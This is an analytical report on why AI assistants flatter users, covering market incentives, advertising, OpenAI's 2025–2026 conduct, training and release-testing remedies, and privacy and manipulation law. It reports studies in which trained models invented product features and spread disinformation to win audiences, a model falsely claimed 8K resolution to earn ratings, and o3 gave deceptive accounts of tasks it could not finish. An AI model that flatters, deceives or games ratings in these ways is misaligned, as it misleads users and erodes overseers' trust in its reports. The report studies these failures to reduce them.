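| Coding | Within minutes for crashes, much later for hidden faults | Less flattery, but not fewer hidden faults |
| Business use by employees | When colleagues or customers check the work | Less flattery |

*Agentic AI and Hallucinations* (2025) models a competitive market in which users leave for good when an assistant makes something up, which gives sellers a reason to put effort into avoiding it. Competition lowers the price only to the point where keeping a customer is still worth that effort. But users in the model notice every fabrication, so it does not cover undeserved praise that users never detect.

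Competing assistants can also make flattery easier to notice. Some of the Reddit users Noshin and colleagues studied gave the same prompts to Claude or Gemini and got criticism where ChatGPT had offered praise. Flattery mostly irritated people in technical and business conversations.

Use may be shifting towards tasks where discipline is weaker. Rijo (2026), in *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot*, reports OpenAI data showing that work's share of consumer requests fell from 51.6% to 32.2% and that advice overtook writing.

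Conlon and Schwardmann ran the best direct test of demand for flattery. Their 1,500 participants made decisions about investments, forecasts, sharing money and other standard problems in economics. Some discussed a decision with an ordinary chatbot, which was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the participant's first inclination. Others used a version instructed to be more sycophantic, and the difference was 59 points.

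Participants rated the more sycophantic version 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable on a five-point scale. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to choose it for a later task, though that difference could be due to chance. They cared more about which model they got, choosing GPT-5.2 over GPT-4o by 5.6 percentage points.

Extra flattery also made the advice less useful. The ordinary chatbot led people away from their first inclinations and reduced their errors on questions with a correct answer. The sycophantic version hardly changed their choices and seems to have reduced errors less, yet it left people more certain that they had chosen well. Users who judge an assistant by how confident they feel would therefore not notice that its advice was less useful.

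Conlon and Schwardmann did not test a less sycophantic chatbot, so it remains possible that companies already provide about as much flattery as users like. This would also fit the results of Cheng and colleagues, who compared approval with outright disapproval. Competition would then give companies a reason to make their assistants moderately flattering, but no reason to go further. That conclusion applies to the average user making fairly impersonal decisions. A company could still do well by serving the minority who want much more affirmation, or by using its assistant's memory to identify them.

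### Models trained to win an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to compete for customers, voters and social media users, then measured how often the models misled these audiences. The models wrote sales pitches for Amazon products, campaign statements for real candidates and posts about news stories. GPT-4o-mini simulated twenty people, who each compared two messages about the same item, commented on them and chose one.

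One training method taught the model to imitate the message that most of the audience preferred. The other, text feedback, also taught it to predict the audience's comments. The models were instructed to stay truthful.

The researchers tested the models on 1,024 new items for each task and had GPT-4o look for harmful content. The table gives the results for text feedback. A trained model that had not improved would win 50% of its contests against the untrained one.

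| Task and harm | Model | Contests won after training | Messages with the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, misrepresenting the product | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% → 1.3% |
| | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections, disinformation | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% → 7.2% |
| | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Social media, disinformation | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% → 4.8% |
| | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% → 5.5% |

Populist rhetoric and encouragement of unsafe behaviour also became more common. One trained model advertised a watch case as silicone, a detail it had invented. Another gave the death toll of a bombing as 80 instead of at least 78.

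The paper's best-known figures make the trade-off look more clear-cut than it was. The abstract pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from two Llama models trained by different methods. The model with the 6.3% sales gain had a 5.7% rise in deceptive marketing. For elections, the abstract combines Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's rise in disinformation. Low starting rates also make relative increases look large. Qwen's 40% rise in misrepresented products under text feedback amounts to about four more pitches in 1,024.

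The harms also depended on how El and Zou described the simulated audience. When they used age, income and similar traits instead of short biographies, populism and misrepresentation still rose, but election disinformation stayed the same on average and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

The gain in persuasion carried over to real people. In 925 comparisons of product descriptions, they preferred those from a trained Llama model 56.2% of the time, almost exactly the rate the simulation had predicted. But they only said which description made them more likely to buy. They never received the products, so they could not discover a false claim, such as that a watch case was silicone. El and Zou acknowledge that real users can draw on outside knowledge and penalise made-up claims.

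The experiment also did not vary the amount of competition, and a monopolist that wanted to sell more could train its model in the same way. The audience could not check the messages, so in terms of the earlier example, its chance of discovering a mistake was close to zero. The results are therefore better evidence about training a model for the approval of such an audience than about competition between companies.

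### Subscriptions, advertising and business contracts

A company that charges a flat subscription earns money when customers renew and spends money on computing for each message they send. It profits most from subscribers who get good work done quickly and keep paying. Long conversations have no value to the company in themselves, but flattery can still help it by making people attached to the assistant.

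Advertising lets a company earn money from the time users spend with its assistant. According to OpenAI's help page on ChatGPT ads, advertisers can pay for each view or click, and the system chooses ads partly based on the current conversation. OpenAI launched ads in February 2026, and by October they were in 83 countries, with more than 100,000 advertisers, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*. Ad revenue reached a rate of $1 billion a year by the end of August, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) reports a rate of $3 billion after the Cyber Monday sales, up from $2 billion before the holidays.

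These sums are still small for each user. OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) puts ChatGPT's audience at 1.2 billion people a week, so $3 billion a year is about $2.50 per person. ChatGPT Go, a cheap subscription that can also carry ads, cost $8 a month when it launched in the US in January. One Go subscriber pays as much in a year as about 38 average users bring in through ads. OpenAI loses far more money when bad work drives away a subscriber than it can earn when a free user chats for an extra evening, although that could change if ads keep growing this fast.

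OpenAI also lets free users refuse ads if they accept fewer free messages a day. If the data from an extra message were worth more than the computing costs, the company would have little reason to impose this limit. But the limit may also be meant to push people towards paying, so it is only weak evidence that the data are worth too little to support the argument about time spent.

Economists have begun to model these choices. In *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026), a monopolist offers plans that differ in price, quality and number of ads. Ads make the assistant less helpful but can pay for a better model, so a legal limit on them also has a downside for users. *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines* (2026) compares deciding whether to show an ad to maximise revenue with deciding to maximise social welfare, and finds that the two decisions can differ only where the ad makes little difference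 to revenue. Neither model includes rival companies that choose how much to flatter, so neither can show which prediction is right.

A business contract gives the developer the strongest reason to make its assistant accurate when the buyer's own staff use it, because the buyer suffers from its mistakes. The incentive reverses when a shop buys an assistant to talk to its customers, because the shop wants sales and the customers being flattered aren't the ones paying for the assistant. *Moloch's Bargain* is most relevant to this second kind of contract.

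### OpenAI's targets and its users' protests

OpenAI's conduct in 2025 is the best documented case of a company balancing these incentives. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in early 2023 OpenAI began tracking how often people used ChatGPT, which was controversial inside the company. By April 2025, the rate at which people returned daily or weekly had become an important measure. OpenAI describes its aim as "healthy engagement" and regards a return visit as a sign that ChatGPT was useful.

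Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) reported in the *Wall Street Journal* article *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* that OpenAI trained GPT-4o on users' choices between two answers. ChatGPT collected millions of these choices a day. People who worked on the model told the newspaper that early versions trained heavily on this data improved little on tests of science and reasoning. But those versions did very well on LM Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), and the approach brought a "wow" increase in daily users.

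This account supports the claim that user data can attract more users, but gives little support to the claim that it gives a company a lasting lead. By November 2025, Google's Gemini 3 had overtaken OpenAI's models on LM Arena.

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and described it as less effusively agreeable than GPT-4o. Many users found it cold, and some felt that they had lost a friend. OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. Within four months, OpenAI's users had protested against too much flattery and then against too little. The two protests may well have come from different people, which is a reason to doubt that a single level of flattery could satisfy everyone.

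Competition then increased the pressure to please users. In October Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange", telling staff that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the safer model wasn't connecting with users. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, one goal was to have 5% more daily users by the end of the year. Schechner and colleagues report that in December Altman declared a "code red" and called for "better use of user signals". Some staff had earlier warned that relying too heavily on these signals could make a model unsafe. Altman believed that the company had dealt with the worst effects, and a spokeswoman said it balanced user feedback with expert review and extensive testing.

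The code red also delayed work on advertising, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). The argument about data predicts this choice of users over immediate revenue, but a company that simply feared losing customers would do the same. Rivalry also pushed towards goals other than flattery. OpenAI's head of products wanted ChatGPT to become faster and more reliable, and in October the company reported a 65% fall in responses that broke its guidelines on mental health.

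OpenAI retired GPT-4o on 13 February 2026, despite renewed protests. One user wrote that every model could say "I love you" but only GPT-4o had made them feel it. OpenAI said that 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. Fortune (2026) put this at about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. If the percentage referred to ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users, the number would be 900,000. If only subscribers could choose the model, either figure understates its appeal. The retirement shows that a company under competitive pressure can still refuse a devoted minority, at least when that minority is a small part of its business.

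A month earlier, OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) had set out principles for ads, including "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." It also promised that ads would not influence answers and that, during the first test, they would not appear near subjects such as mental health or politics. That exclusion removes the direct ad revenue from prolonging a conversation about depression, though a user who often has such conversations may see ads in others. According to a commentary published by Advisor Perspectives (2026), the promise about time spent is harder to keep than those about ads and personal data.

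There is good reason to care about how much time people spend on ChatGPT. In a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, although people who were already lonely may have used it more. But OpenAI's promise doesn't cover the number of daily users, which the company was trying to raise in October 2025. Somebody who uses ChatGPT for two minutes a day and somebody who uses it for five hours each count as one daily user. OpenAI could therefore keep this promise and still release whichever version brings the most people back each day.

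## What developers can change in training and release

A company that has promised not to optimise for time spent still has to decide how to collect ratings, how much they should count in training, and whether a good A/B test result is enough to justify releasing a model. Better decisions can reduce flattery. They also change the value of a large user base, sometimes increasing it.

### Asking later and asking better questions

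The bakery owner rated her assistant's answer before she had sold any bread. Her provider could ask her to rate it again once the shop has been open for six months, but by then the provider would have replaced the model that advised her.

In ordinary RLHF, a rater has to guess whether the assistant's advice will work out, so the assistant can earn a better rating by making the rater more optimistic. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposes reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, in which a language model simulates what happens after the user acts on the advice, and the rater sees this outcome before rating the advice. The simulating model need not see the conversation, so overselling a product does not improve what the simulated buyer receives.

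The researchers tested this mainly in an invented shop. Each customer needed a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, but only the chatbot could see which of three products had that feature. Buying nothing scored 0 and buying an unsuitable product scored −1. Buying a suitable product scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. A larger model simulated the customers and the outcomes.

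When Liang and colleagues trained a small Llama model on immediate ratings, the ratings rose while the customers' true score fell below zero. In one example, the model falsely described two products as having 8K resolution. When they trained it on ratings given in hindsight, the ratings and true score rose together. They then had 200 people each shop with one of two trained versions of Llama-3-8B.

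| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

An A/B test that used only the first rating would have found the two models about equally good.

Shopping suits this method because a television either has 8K resolution or doesn't, whereas a bakery's prospects are much harder to simulate. Liang and colleagues argue that the assistant has no incentive to exploit the simulator's mistakes, because those mistakes don't depend on what it tells the user. But the mistakes still affect the reward, so a simulator that is too optimistic about bakeries will reward encouragement that real bakers would regret following. The benefit outside shopping was also small. On a general sycophancy test, where lower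 is better, the original model scored 0.685, the one trained on immediate ratings 0.700 and the one trained with hindsight 0.667.

Simulated hindsight makes a large user base less valuable, since a company without users can run it. But asking real users follow-up questions makes it more valuable, because only a provider with many customers can learn how thousands of leases turned out. A rival would find those records harder to replace than thumbs-up ratings.

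Providers can also ask users narrower questions. An assistant's charm is less likely to affect the answer to "Did the airline confirm your seat?" than the answer to "Was this answer helpful?", but users can answer the narrower question only once they can check the result.

Developers could also ask randomly chosen users for ratings, since those who volunteer them may not be typical. In the earlier example, users gave a thumbs-up to 66% of flattering answers and 60% of candid ones. With about 1,200 ratings of each kind, that gap would be three standard errors. A small company could collect that many, so random sampling reduces the advantage of having more ratings. But the requests interrupt people, and those who ignore them may differ from those who answer. Random sampling also doesn't correct for users who sincerely prefer flattery.

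### Limiting what a click can reward

The simplest way to limit the influence of user ratings is to give them a low weight in training. In Meta's comparison of weights, a lower weight led to a smaller gain in heart reactions. Han and colleagues found that trying out several weights was effective against over-optimisation, but even a low weight still rewards flattery a little every time.

For future work, they suggest a stricter rule that counts the heart score only when an answer already scores well for helpfulness. Suppose candid answers about bakeries reliably score higher for helpfulness than flattering ones. A minimum score between the two would rule out the flattering answers, so users' clicks could only affect the choice among candid ones. This would avoid the problem with low weights, but only where the helpfulness model can recognise flattery.

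Deleting bad ratings has worked less well. Han and colleagues used a small safety classifier to remove examples that taught the heart model to give justified refusals low scores. The improvement was marginal, so they left the examples in and relied on the separate safety reward. Williams and colleagues had similar trouble with filters in their simulations.

A more promising use of ratings is to find faults without rewarding the model for praise. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a system card (the safety report that a company publishes with a model), describes a test built from ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged factual errors. The new models answer the same requests, and a grading model with web access checks the facts. Error rates were roughly 60% lower for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30% lower for the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna than for GPT-5.5 Instant.

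OpenAI describes a test built from conversations that users have flagged. Users don't decide what counts as a good answer, so a false answer gets no credit for charming them. A developer could build a training reward in the same way. The method misses errors that users welcome, such as confirmation of a false belief. It also preserves some of the leader's advantage, because a newcomer has no flagged conversations. The remaining advantage is probably modest, since a test set needs far fewer examples than a reward model does.

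### Rewarding candour directly

After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI scored answers for sycophancy in conversations resembling real ChatGPT use and made the score part of the training reward, according to its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). On a fixed set of difficult messages, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model. In early A/B tests, GPT-5 gave sycophantic answers 69% less often to free users and 75% less often to paying users.

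GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in many other ways, so the new reward may not account for all of the improvement. OpenAI also doesn't say whether the same grader produced both the reward and the test scores. If it did, the model may have partly learned which problems that grader misses. But Kirgis and colleagues, working outside OpenAI, also found much less harmful behaviour in GPT-5, so a good part of the improvement is probably real. Opinions differ on how much product quality suffered, and many users found GPT-5 cold and wanted GPT-4o back.

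User preferences also still influenced which of several models answered each request. GPT-5 came with a router, a program that makes this choice, and OpenAI continuously trained it on signals that included which responses users preferred and when they switched models. If users prefer a more flattering model's answers, such a router can learn to send requests to that model, even if no model has trained on users' clicks.

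The same card describes a remedy for the failed bookings in the simulations by Williams and colleagues. OpenAI gave its GPT-5 reasoning model tasks with disabled tools or missing information and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't finish. In browsing tests with broken tools, 11% of its responses were deceptive, compared with 61% for its predecessor, o3. When researchers removed the image from questions about a chart, the rates were 9% for GPT-5 and 87% for o3. The tests resemble the training tasks, so the improvement may be smaller for unfamiliar failures. Developers can create as many of these training tasks as they like without involving users.

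### Correcting the reward model

A developer that wants to keep an existing reward model can subtract a penalty for agreeing with false beliefs. Shapira and colleagues worked out how large the penalty has to be. In the notation used earlier, training multiplies the odds of a flattering answer by m₁/m₀, where m₁ is the average of e^(r/β) over the starting model's flattering answers and m₀ is the same average over its candid ones. A penalty of λ on each flattering answer divides those odds by e^(λ/β). The two effects cancel when

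λ = β · ln(m₁/m₀)

If m₁ is smaller than m₀, no penalty is needed. Shapira and colleagues prove that the resulting model is the closest to what ordinary training would have produced, among all models that flatter no more than the starting model. In theory, then, it loses as little as possible of what a model would ordinarily learn from the ratings.

In the basic bakery example, λ is 0.26, the gap between the two scores, and flattery stays at 10% instead of rising to 59%. In the example where one flattering answer in a hundred is exceptionally charming, flattery's average score is lower than candour's, so a developer who compared averages would set no penalty, and 95% of answers would flatter. The formula gives a penalty of 0.52, which brings flattery back to 10%. But the penalty doesn't control how persuasive the flattery is, and nearly all that remains is of the charming kind, which made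 up only 0.1% of the original model's answers.

It also does not remove any sycophancy the model had before training on ratings. For example, most of the models that Yang and colleagues tested often accepted a user's framing of a problem from the start.

The penalty requires a detector that recognises both a false belief and an answer that endorses it. Shapira and colleagues cite experiments by Papadatos and Freedman (2024) in which subtracting an agreement signal from the reward reduced sycophancy. But they warn that a detector can confuse neutrality with mild endorsement, and that a model in training may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. They haven't tested their own formula in training.

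Other methods change the training examples. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) describes one in which researchers ask the model a plain question, such as what 2 + 2 is, then ask it again, adding that the user likes the answer 5. They train the model to respond to the second version as it did to the first. The current model produces the target answers, so nobody has to rate them. But this training can only make the model as good as it is on plain questions, and its answers to those may already be too kind about a business plan, for example.

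*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) keeps the biased ratings and labels them. In an experiment on addition problems, the label shows the model how strongly its evaluator rewards agreement. When the model is used, the label is set to zero, a stricter level than any in training. Real users' ratings have no such label, so a provider would have to estimate how suggestible each user is, and those estimates could also be used to manipulate them.

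None of these methods alone is likely to address every kind of sycophancy. Yao and colleagues found that deferring to a claim and backing down under objection arise at different stages of training. They also found that when an objection named an alternative answer, most of the fully trained models abandoned answers they were confident in as often as answers they were unsure of. Making a model more confident in its facts would therefore not be enough, and developers probably need to train it on objections as well.

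A developer can also replace users' judgement with written principles, AI judges or experts. Shapira and colleagues think their results support this, because they trace the bias to people's preferences. But written principles can contain the same bias, as did the rules for social harmony that Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested. Experts can catch such mistakes, but they are slow and expensive. All these methods reduce the value of having many users, though using experts favours companies with money.

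### Tests that can stop a release

In May 2025, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat problems with honesty, reliability or personality as reasons to block a launch. It said it would block launches based on indirect measurements or testers' impressions, even if A/B tests looked good. It also promised to give testers' impressions more weight, explain each update's known limitations, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. In its first statement, a few days earlier, it had promised to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction" when using feedback.

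The GPT-5 card followed in August 2025 with the sycophancy scores described above. In October, OpenAI added tests for mental health and for emotional reliance on ChatGPT. Its later cards for ChatGPT's default models give less detail on sycophancy. The safety, health and factual-accuracy results in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) include no sycophancy score, and the contents of the August 2026 card for GPT-5.6 list no section on it. Outsiders therefore can't use these cards to check whether GPT-5's improvement lasted. OpenAI may still run such tests privately, and *Egy korszak véget ér*, an October 2026 article in the Hungarian trade publication PCWPlus, reports that the company is increasingly emphasising getting ChatGPT to contradict users when it should.

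The newer cards cover long conversations, which single-answer tests miss. A simulated user responds to the model, and OpenAI checks each of the model's replies instead of only the last. The table shows the share of replies that complied with OpenAI's policies, first for two successive updates of GPT-5.5 Instant and then for GPT-5.6 Sol, which replaced it.

| Subject | May 2026 | June 2026 | August 2026 (Sol) |
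|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 98.1% | 99.1% | 98.1% |
| Emotional reliance | 98.8% | 98.9% | 96.1% |
| Self-harm | 85.2% | 96.7% | 90.1% |

These conversations are deliberately difficult, so the failure rates are weak evidence about ordinary use. The scores are also percentages of replies, not of conversations. A score of 96% could mean that every reply failed in one conversation out of 25. If the failures were scattered at random, more than half of all 20-reply conversations would have at least one.

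Failures on the self-harm test rose from 3.3% to 9.9% of replies, a statistically significant increase. OpenAI released the model anyway, explaining that it had seen no increase in undesirable responses during online tests. It said it would investigate why the two kinds of test gave different results.

This resembles the decision of April 2025, when good results from users outweighed a warning. But in 2026 OpenAI looked at how the model behaved with users rather than at what they liked, which is much better evidence. It is still weak evidence about serious failures, because they are rare. If the old model gives one dangerous reply in 100,000 conversations and the new one gives three, a live test with 100,000 conversations for each model would on average find one case against three, and chance could easily hide that difference. The card doesn't give the size of the online test.

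A company could settle such conflicts by writing the rule before it sees the results. For example, it could let a live test override a failed safety test only if the live test was large enough to detect a deterioration of the same size. If experienced testers felt that a model was slightly off, as they did with GPT-4o, the company would hold the release while independent graders looked for the specific problem. This would cause some false alarms and delay releases. OpenAI already accepts these drawbacks for other risks. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes alignment tests that can block even internal use, which the company introduced as part of its safeguards for a model with dangerous hacking abilities.

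### Vulnerable users and the provider's own data

An average score can hide harm to a small group. In August 2026 OpenAI began publishing separate results for users under 18. GPT-5.6 Sol met the standard for teenagers in 92.1% of the tests on emotional reliance but only 80.8% of those on eating disorders. The June version of GPT-5.5 Instant had met it in 63.5% of the eating disorder tests. The Astra card reports further improvement in all six categories. Its rules against encouraging exclusive or dependent relationships apply to users of every age.

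Providers can group users by age fairly easily, because they can ask for it or estimate it, but susceptibility to flattery is harder to identify. Testers would have to write messages and memory profiles that suggest loneliness, mania or unusual trust in the assistant, then compare the answers with those given to other users. An early trial with volunteers can't replace these tests, because people who sign up to test software may be quite unlike those most at risk.

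Good release tests can also strengthen the leading company. OpenAI builds many of its tests from difficult ChatGPT conversations, and it used de-identified user traffic to estimate rates of disallowed content for GPT-5.5. A newcomer has no such conversations, and simulated users are only a partial substitute. A provider could therefore stop training on its users' ratings and still get safer models from having more users.

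### What companies say they will optimise

OpenAI's promise to value long-term satisfaction is an improvement on counting immediate clicks, as long as it measures satisfaction by more than return visits. The version of GPT-4o that it had to withdraw also scored better on return visits.

Meta's researchers have been more open about wanting to use such signals. Han and colleagues list retention, engagement and trust as future training targets, along with firmer limits on reward hacking. They also admit that changes caused by user ratings are hard to interpret, because users rather than researchers decide what gets rewarded. Training on retention would make the changes even harder to interpret, since people return for many reasons that have little to do with any particular answer.

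Anthropic's policy allows it to train on conversations that users have rated. It is unclear from this permission whether Anthropic uses a thumbs-up as a reward, as a way to find faults, or both. The risk that the model learns to flatter users depends mostly on that choice.

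## Laws on consent, manipulation and disclosure

According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company may train on a whole conversation if a user rates it with one click, even if that user has opted out of training. Most of the laws that apply to training on user feedback govern permission to use people's data. A few prohibit manipulation, and hardly any require a company to disclose what it rewards.

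### Default settings and the thumbs-up exception

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator User Privacy* (2025) compared seven developers in July 2025 and found that all except Anthropic trained on users' inputs by default.

A few weeks later, Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) gave existing users of its consumer plans until 8 October to decide whether to allow training. After that date, they had to choose before they could continue using Claude. The company keeps chats for five years if the user agrees to training and for 30 days otherwise. Anthropic presents the decision as a free choice. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, describes the change as a move from opt-in to opt-out, because the new policy permits training unless the user turns the setting off.

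*User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford review of six American developers' privacy policies, found that all six appeared to train on users' chats by default. Some kept the data indefinitely, and four appeared to include children's chats. Some companies offered no way to opt out, according to Stanford CIS's *Be Careful What You Tell Your AI Chatbot*. The word "appeared" is needed because such policies are hard to interpret. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) found them long, vague and written for readers with a college education.

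Users can now control ordinary chats on the three assistants in the table, but the rules for rated conversations are looser.

| Assistant | Ordinary chats | Conversations the user has rated |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | OpenAI may train on them unless the user opts out | OpenAI may train on them even after an opt-out |
| Claude | Anthropic may train on them if the user's setting allows it | Anthropic may keep them for five years and train on them |
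| Gemini | An activity setting controls whether Google uses them to improve its models | Google may keep them and have staff review them |

The Gemini row combines Google's own help page with ConductAtlas' *Feedback Data Retention and Use*, a summary by a service that tracks companies' terms.

There is a case for the exception, because clicking is deliberate and Anthropic shows people a notice when they do it. But someone who clicks thumbs-down because of one wrong date probably doesn't mean to share the ten earlier messages about their marriage.

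The exception also makes the opt-out a weaker protection against flattery. When the bakery owner opts out, her provider can no longer train on her unrated chats, which annotators could have judged by written guidelines. It can still train on the conversation in which she gave a thumbs-up to praise for her plan. Opting out of training also does not affect how the provider chooses which model version to release.

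### Europe's rules on training

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires a company to have a legal basis for using personal data, such as the person's consent or a "legitimate interest" of the company that the person's own interests and rights don't outweigh. AI companies often rely on legitimate interest, and lawyers dispute whether it covers training. A person can object, but the objection may come too late to undo training that has already happened. Anthropic warns that such rights are limited and that acting on requests about its training data is complex.

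The European Commission wants to settle the dispute in favour of the companies. Its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws, includes a clause confirming that they may rely on legitimate interest to train AI, as Loyens & Loeff's *The Digital Omnibus* explains. Member states at first opposed the clause in their April 2026 draft, a stricter position than that of the EU's data protection authorities, which had accepted it with safeguards. Agence Europe ran the headline *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*, but on 21 October the Council, which represents the member states, agreed a negotiating position that includes the clause.

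According to *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026), a company would be able to use personal data to develop or run an AI system without asking for consent, but it would have to put safeguards in place and respect objections. Sensitive data, such as health information, could be in the training data only incidentally. A company that found such data would have to delete them or, if that was technically impossible, keep them out of the system's answers.

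None of this is law yet. The European Parliament expects to agree its position in February 2027 and must then negotiate with the Council and the Commission. Stroebele Romero (2026) reports in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* that the Parliament's political groups still held very different positions in early October.

The privacy group noyb argues in *AI* (2026) that the clause would make nearly any use of personal data lawful "in the context of AI", and that the listed safeguards merely repeat duties companies already have. On Cornelißen's narrower reading, companies would still have to weigh their interests against those of the people concerned, because the clause refers to the existing rule on legitimate interest. This reading seems closer to the wording that Cornelißen reports. But the company does the weighing first, and a user who disagrees has to complain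 to a regulator or go to court.

The restriction on sensitive data could matter more for flattery. A company that deliberately collected rated conversations about depression to train a reward model would struggle to claim that the health data in them was incidental. The restriction usually wouldn't cover conversations about a quarrel with a sister or a plan to open a bakery, although users reward flattery in those too.

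### China's consent rule

China regulates a narrower group of products more closely. Its measures on human-like AI services, which took effect on 15 July 2026, cover services that imitate a person's character and way of talking to provide continuing emotional interaction. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) notes that the measures exclude customer service, work assistants and educational tools that don't provide such interaction, and probably don't apply to providers based abroad.

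The draft would have required providers to get each user's separate consent before training on any data from that user's interactions. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) called this the draft's most burdensome operating requirement. Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* predicted that companies would find such data almost impossible to obtain and that their products would become less competitive.

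The final version is much weaker. It requires separate consent only for training on sensitive personal information, according to the full translation in City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). In China, sensitive information includes health, religion and finances. A companion app therefore doesn't need separate consent to train on a user's pleased reaction to being told she was right about her sister.

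Where the rule does apply, it could reduce the reward for flattering people about their illnesses. It could also remove useful complaints, such as a thumbs-down for bad medical advice. The model might still flatter ill people, because behaviour learned on one subject can spread to others, as it did in the simulations by Williams and colleagues.

The same article forbids providers from passing interaction data to third parties unless the user clearly agrees or another law allows it, so a small rival can't simply buy the data. But it also requires providers to let users copy their chat history, which makes it easier for users to take what an assistant remembers about them to another service.

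### Does asking permission protect the leader?

A consent rule would leave everyone with less data, but whether this weakens a data moat depends on how much data an assistant needs. In the earlier learning-curve example, the incumbent had 100 million ratings and the entrant had 10 million. Suppose that both must ask for consent and one user in ten agrees. The table shows the difference in quality between the two assistants. A larger *k* means slower learning.

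| k | Quality gap without the rule | Quality gap with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.00 | 0.37 |
| 10 million | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| 39 million | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| 1 billion | 0.09 | 0.01 |

When learning is fast, a rule that reduces the number of ratings hurts the entrant more, because the incumbent has more ratings than it needs. When learning is slow, the rule hurts the incumbent more. If performance rises with the logarithm of the number of ratings, as Chai's results suggest, cutting both firms' ratings by the same percentage leaves the gap between them unchanged.

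Real consent rates would differ between companies. People may agree more readily when they know the company or already depend on its product. Writing notices, recording choices and answering objections also has a fixed cost, which is a heavier burden for a company with few customers. A rule that covers only new data lets the leader keep what it has already collected, although old conversations lose value quickly.

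Noyb uses a similar argument against relaxing the law. It says the Council's clause would mainly benefit companies that have been collecting Europeans' data for years, since most European firms have neither the data nor the money to compete with them. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) recommends adopting the Commission's version of the clause. Both arguments could be partly true, because permission to train helps everyone who has data, and the leaders have the most.

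Economists have studied competition after the GDPR took effect in May 2018, though not among AI companies. In *Privacy and Market Concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg found that one week later, websites used 15% fewer outside suppliers of advertising, visitor statistics and similar services, and concentration among these suppliers had risen by 17%. Google and Facebook gained share. The overall change had faded by the end of 2018, but it persisted in advertising. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janssen, Kesler and colleagues estimated that the law drove about a third of apps out of Google's app store and halved the number of new ones.

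These studies show that privacy rules can hurt small companies, but the findings only partly apply to AI assistants. Websites dropped minor suppliers partly to avoid legal risk from other companies' handling of data. An assistant's provider collects ratings directly from its own users, so nobody can drop it in the same way. The app study is more relevant because many apps also deal directly with their users, but an app may close because of the cost of compliance rather than the loss of data.

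Consent can also make the ratings more biased. In an earlier example, 20% of users were susceptible to flattery. Suppose that 60% of them consent to training, because they are fond of the assistant, but only 20% of the others do. Susceptible users then supply 43% of the ratings. In the training data, the thumbs-up rate rises from 66% to 73% for flattery and falls from 60% to 57% for candour. One round of training at the same strength as before makes about 99% of answers flattering instead of 59%. Nobody has measured whether susceptible users are more likely to consent. A provider could check for this skew by comparing the people who agree with those who refuse.

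### The EU's ban on manipulation

A prohibition on manipulation applies even if the user has consented to training. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has prohibited certain manipulative systems since February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The main ban applies only if all of these conditions hold:

- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
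- Their aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- Someone makes a decision that they would not otherwise have made.
- The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

A separate ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities caused by people's age, disability or social or economic situation. It, too, applies only where significant harm is at least reasonably likely.

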